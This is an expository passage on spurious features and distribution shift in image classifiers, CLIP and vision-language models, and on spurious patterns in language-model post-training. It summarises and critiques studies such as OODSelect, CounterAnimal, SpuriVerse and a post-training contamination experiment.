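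Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can even do worse on changed data. Teney and colleagues showed this in 2023 on some real data sets by examining a more diverse selection of models. The earlier plots may therefore look regular partly because the models in them were similar.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions that can produce a downward slope. Some training labels must be wrong, and the inputs must have many nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using the nuisance features. This may add few errors on ordinary test data, but a shift that moves all those features in an unfavorable direction can cause many. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift. According to Sanyal and colleagues, a spurious feature can worsen the problem by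 overshadowing the more complex core features, which enlarges the set of nuisance features.

### Estimating the loss without labels

To place a model on the plot, an engineer needs labeled images from the new source. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a way to estimate the model's position without those labels, by measuring how often two networks give the same answer on ordinary images and on new ones. The method works when accuracy follows a line, because agreement then follows nearly the same line.

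Suppose two networks agree on 90% of ordinary images and 78% of new ones. The probit of their agreement falls by 0.5. If the line has a slope of 1, a network with 76% accuracy on ordinary images should get about 58% of the new ones right. With more pairs of networks, one can also estimate the slope.

This method can fail badly when the networks share a shortcut. In the noisy-shape case, two classifiers that both follow the background agree on every image before and after the shift, so the method predicts no drop in accuracy, but accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy from unlabeled data, including agreement and several that use the model's own confidence, on 1,444 trained models and 29 changed data sets. Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, but they generally failed on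 natural shifts.

### Large subsets on which better models do worse

An upward line describes an average over all the changed images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched inside that average for images on which higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

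1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, and record which changed images each one classifies correctly.
2. Give every changed image a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights with Adam to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and weighted accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty that holds the number of selected images near a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

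Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets with a reversal were:

| Task | Changed test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with or without findings | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor tissue, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
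| Tumor tissue, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect doesn't merely pick hard images. The reversal was weaker but remained when Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one family of architectures and tested them with another.

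Three quarters of the images can show a reversal while the whole set shows the opposite, because correlation measures how regular a relation is and can be strong even when the effect is tiny. Suppose that between the weakest and the strongest model, accuracy falls by 2 points on 77% of the images and rises by 40 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 40 = 7.7 points. A hospital would care more about the size of the fall than about the share of images affected.

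The cause could also be a difference in labeling rather than a spurious feature. If the new hospital labels some conditions differently from the training hospitals, a model that has learned the training hospitals' convention better will be marked wrong more often. In the chest X-rays, patients in a category called "Pleural Other" made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole set, so the subset differs medically, but either cause could produce that difference. Running the same search on images from the training hospitals would also help. If large reversed subsets appeared there too, the change of hospital could not be their main cause.

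### Whether a clean line is good news

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks for robustness to spurious features don't change those features in a way that hurts accuracy. They therefore don't take the upward lines as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice, which is another possible reading.

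In the noisy-shape case, for example, networks that follow the background have higher ordinary accuracy than those that follow the shape, but lower accuracy after the shift, so the plot would slope downward. Salaudeen, Chiou and their colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reliably tests for spurious features. Under those conditions a strong upward line should not appear, but most widely used benchmarks show one.

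Their argument is a sound objection to using suites such as DomainBed to compare methods, but it doesn't establish how often spurious features do harm in real use. The camera-trap and satellite benchmarks come from real changes of place and time, so a clean line on those benchmarks is some evidence about such changes. If the field kept only benchmarks that break the line, failures would look common because of the selection.

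### CLIP and the breadth of its training data

The lines connect models trained on the same data. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which they trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. To classify an image, it picks the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no ImageNet training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, they compared it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy:

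| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Household objects at odd angles and places (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs that fooled a ResNet (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Both models have the same ImageNet accuracy, so the differences in the other rows approximate CLIP's effective robustness, which ranges from 6 to 74 points. The 74-point figure exaggerates CLIP's advantage because the test's makers picked images that a network similar to the other model had misclassified. Still, no change of objective or optimizer described so far produced gains this large on ordinary photographs and drawings.

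CLIP had more training images than the ResNet, different images, captions instead of class labels, and another loss function. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of these differences. The researchers recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on the photographs and captions. It was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy, so captions and CLIP's loss function don't produce the robustness gain by themselves. Networks trained on web images without captions were about as robust as CLIP models trained on the same images. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images is the main cause of the gain.

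Variety might help because a network that has seen dogs in many styles and places may learn features that work in new ones, or because the training set may contain sketches and toys much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They filtered LAION, a public web collection, removing images that were too similar to the test images until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall, so near-copies of the test images can't be the main explanation.

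But the pruned collection still contained many drawings, though not those closest to the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later sorted web images by style and trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). These models did much worse on drawings and other renditions than models trained on some of them. A large part of CLIP's success on drawings therefore depends on having drawings in its training data, even if they don't need to closely match the test images.

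Further training can also undo some of the benefit. Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by about nine points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the changed data fell slightly. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk in updating all the parameters of a pretrained network. Some parameters may already suit a domain that is missing from the new training data, and SGD can change them because the training loss doesn't measure performance on that domain. The proposed method updates only a small set of parameters whose gradients are large and consistent across the training domains, and it reportedly outperforms earlier methods on DomainBed.

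### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Most of the tests in the table above were designed to challenge ImageNet classifiers. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test for the shortcuts that CLIP models use. It contains natural photographs of animals, divided for each species into a group with common backgrounds and a group with unusual ones. For polar bears, a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 98% of the photographs with snow and 71% of those with grass.

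Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on average than CLIP models when the background changed. This is only weak evidence against the earlier results, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds with the help of a CLIP model, keeping pairs on which its accuracy differed clearly. That choice favors the ImageNet classifiers, just as choosing images that fooled a ResNet favored CLIP. The test still shows that training on hundreds of millions of varied images did not stop CLIP models from using the background.

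Larger CLIP models and models trained on more carefully filtered data lost less accuracy. Adding more web images helped little, as one would expect if polar bears appear mostly on snow throughout the web. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticizes a trend of assuming that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

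### Vision-language models and SpuriVerse

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words and are not trained for one fixed set of labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in these models by starting from real mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious feature, and people checked those and kept 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

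For each remaining question, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 questions, each with its original image, called the anchor, and ten synthetic images containing the feature. They compared these with ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks:

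| Model | Anchors | Synthetic images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the anchors. This is partly because a question entered the set only if GPT-4o got it wrong. Models that make similar mistakes to GPT-4o will also score low, which may be why a small Llama model that does worse on ordinary questions scores higher on the anchors. The synthetic images are a fairer test, and the best models answered about half of those questions correctly. The ordinary questions still aren't a matched comparison, since they differ in content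 as well as in the missing spurious feature.

The 124 questions are 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions it answered. These percentages are minimums, because the filters were strict and GPT-4o made the first selection. A score of 15% on the anchors therefore doesn't measure how often shortcuts mislead a model in ordinary use.

Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the anchors from 16% to 42% by telling it that the image might contain spurious features and asking it to describe them first. This prompt lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by two points. Asking it only to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the anchors to 25%.

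They also fine-tuned two smaller models on about 70% of the spurious correlations, used another 10% for validation and tested the models on the rest:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen anchors | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen anchors | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Anchors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
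| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The improvement carried over to spurious correlations absent from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of using the whole scene, and that some of their ordinary accuracy had depended on shortcuts.

A model could also raise its anchor scores by learning a simpler rule. The most tempting answer is usually wrong in the fine-tuning data, so the model could learn to avoid it. If the questions have either two or four options, the 40.7% score for guessing implies that about 63% have two. A model that always rejected a tempting wrong answer and guessed among the rest would then score 63% + 37%/3, or about 75%, close to the 78% and 80% in the table.

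This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always rejected its first choice would get most ordinary questions wrong, and these two still got 57% and 67% right. But the drops of 14 to 17 points suggest it may be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues could check this with the ten images per question that they already have without the misleading feature. A model that uses the whole scene should do well on both sets of images, while one that tends to reject the obvious answer should do worse when that answer is right.

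The newest models in the comparison, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, and several generations have replaced them since. A later model could score well because its training data included the source benchmarks, which were public. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that neither scaling nor naive fine-tuning easily resolves reliance on spurious features, but it bases this on the logic of ERM and earlier work, not on a test of current models.

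### Spurious patterns in language-model post-training

After pretraining, developers train language models further on examples of good answers, and these examples can contain accidental patterns. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added such patterns to the data. In one data set, the good answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date and the bad ones didn't. In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lay between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

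They compared three methods by training 162 Llama models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each word of a good answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a good and a bad answer. Its loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the good answer than that of the bad one. If only good answers contain a date, making dates more probable raises m for every such pair, whatever the document contains. The third method, KTO, learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

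Which method did better depended on the task. On questions about documents, SFT was usually right 40% to 48% of the time when the pattern was a word or date, against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that SFT keeps more attention on the document because it has to reproduce the entire answer. On arithmetic, DPO and KTO did better than SFT at both levels of contamination. Accuracy changed little when the share of affected examples rose to 90%, and sometimes went up.

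Accuracy fell most clearly on a document task where the good answers in the affected examples were all "no answer". A model that learns this pattern perfectly will refuse most questions, so the pattern is more a wrong lesson than a shortcut. The date pattern is closer to the shortcuts in images, and 90% contamination with it did not always cause a failure. Language models can already do these tasks fairly well when post-training starts, so a core feature they already use may compete with the spurious one from the first step. This could explain the difference from networks trained from scratch, but the experiment doesn't test it.

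Shortcuts can also cause error detectors to fail, because a model that relies on a shortcut can stay confident when it is wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) raises this concern about language models that state false facts. It varies the strength of spurious correlations and examines detectors based on a model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or its internal activity.

### Robustness or coverage

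A broadly trained model can do well on changed data for two reasons. It may have become robust, meaning that its decisions no longer depend on the feature that changed. Or its training distribution may now include such data, in which case the ordinary guarantees of ERM apply and the result is not evidence that the model can handle a shift. For example, sketches are out-of-distribution for a ResNet trained on photographs, but not for a network trained on millions of drawings.

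High effective robustness in a model like CLIP could mean that the model relies less on shortcuts, or only that its training data covered the shifted test distribution. Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models, and ImageNet isn't CLIP's training distribution. A model trained on half photographs and half sketches would score far above the line on sketches even if it used a separate shortcut for each half.

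The chest X-rays and camera traps raise the same difficulty. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on their reversed subsets, without training them on the benchmarks. This time, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen these public data sets during training, or both parts of each benchmark may have been equally new to them. In either case, the models would have faced no shift between the two parts.

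Broad training data is often good enough in practice. If a wildlife classifier is trained on images of grassland, snow and desert in every season, few of the scenes it is used on will be truly new. But broad data gives no reason to expect success on cases it doesn't cover, and since no method can handle every possible shift, it matters which cases those are. Records from a hospital that has never put them on the internet are a likely example.

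The most direct way to distinguish robustness from coverage is to remove one kind of data from the training set, retrain the model and measure how much its accuracy on that kind falls. A robust model should lose little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for drawings and found a large loss, which favors coverage as the explanation in that case. The experiment requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, so for most commercial models only the developers could run it.

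Outsiders can test a model with new sets of images that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same polar bear on snow, on grass and in a library. A robust model should be about equally accurate on all three. If the model instead depends on its training data covering each combination of animal and background, accuracy should fall as the combination becomes rarer in that data. A public collection such as LAION can give a rough idea of how rare each combination is. Researchers would have to make the images after the model's training ended and keep them private, or the next model might train on them.
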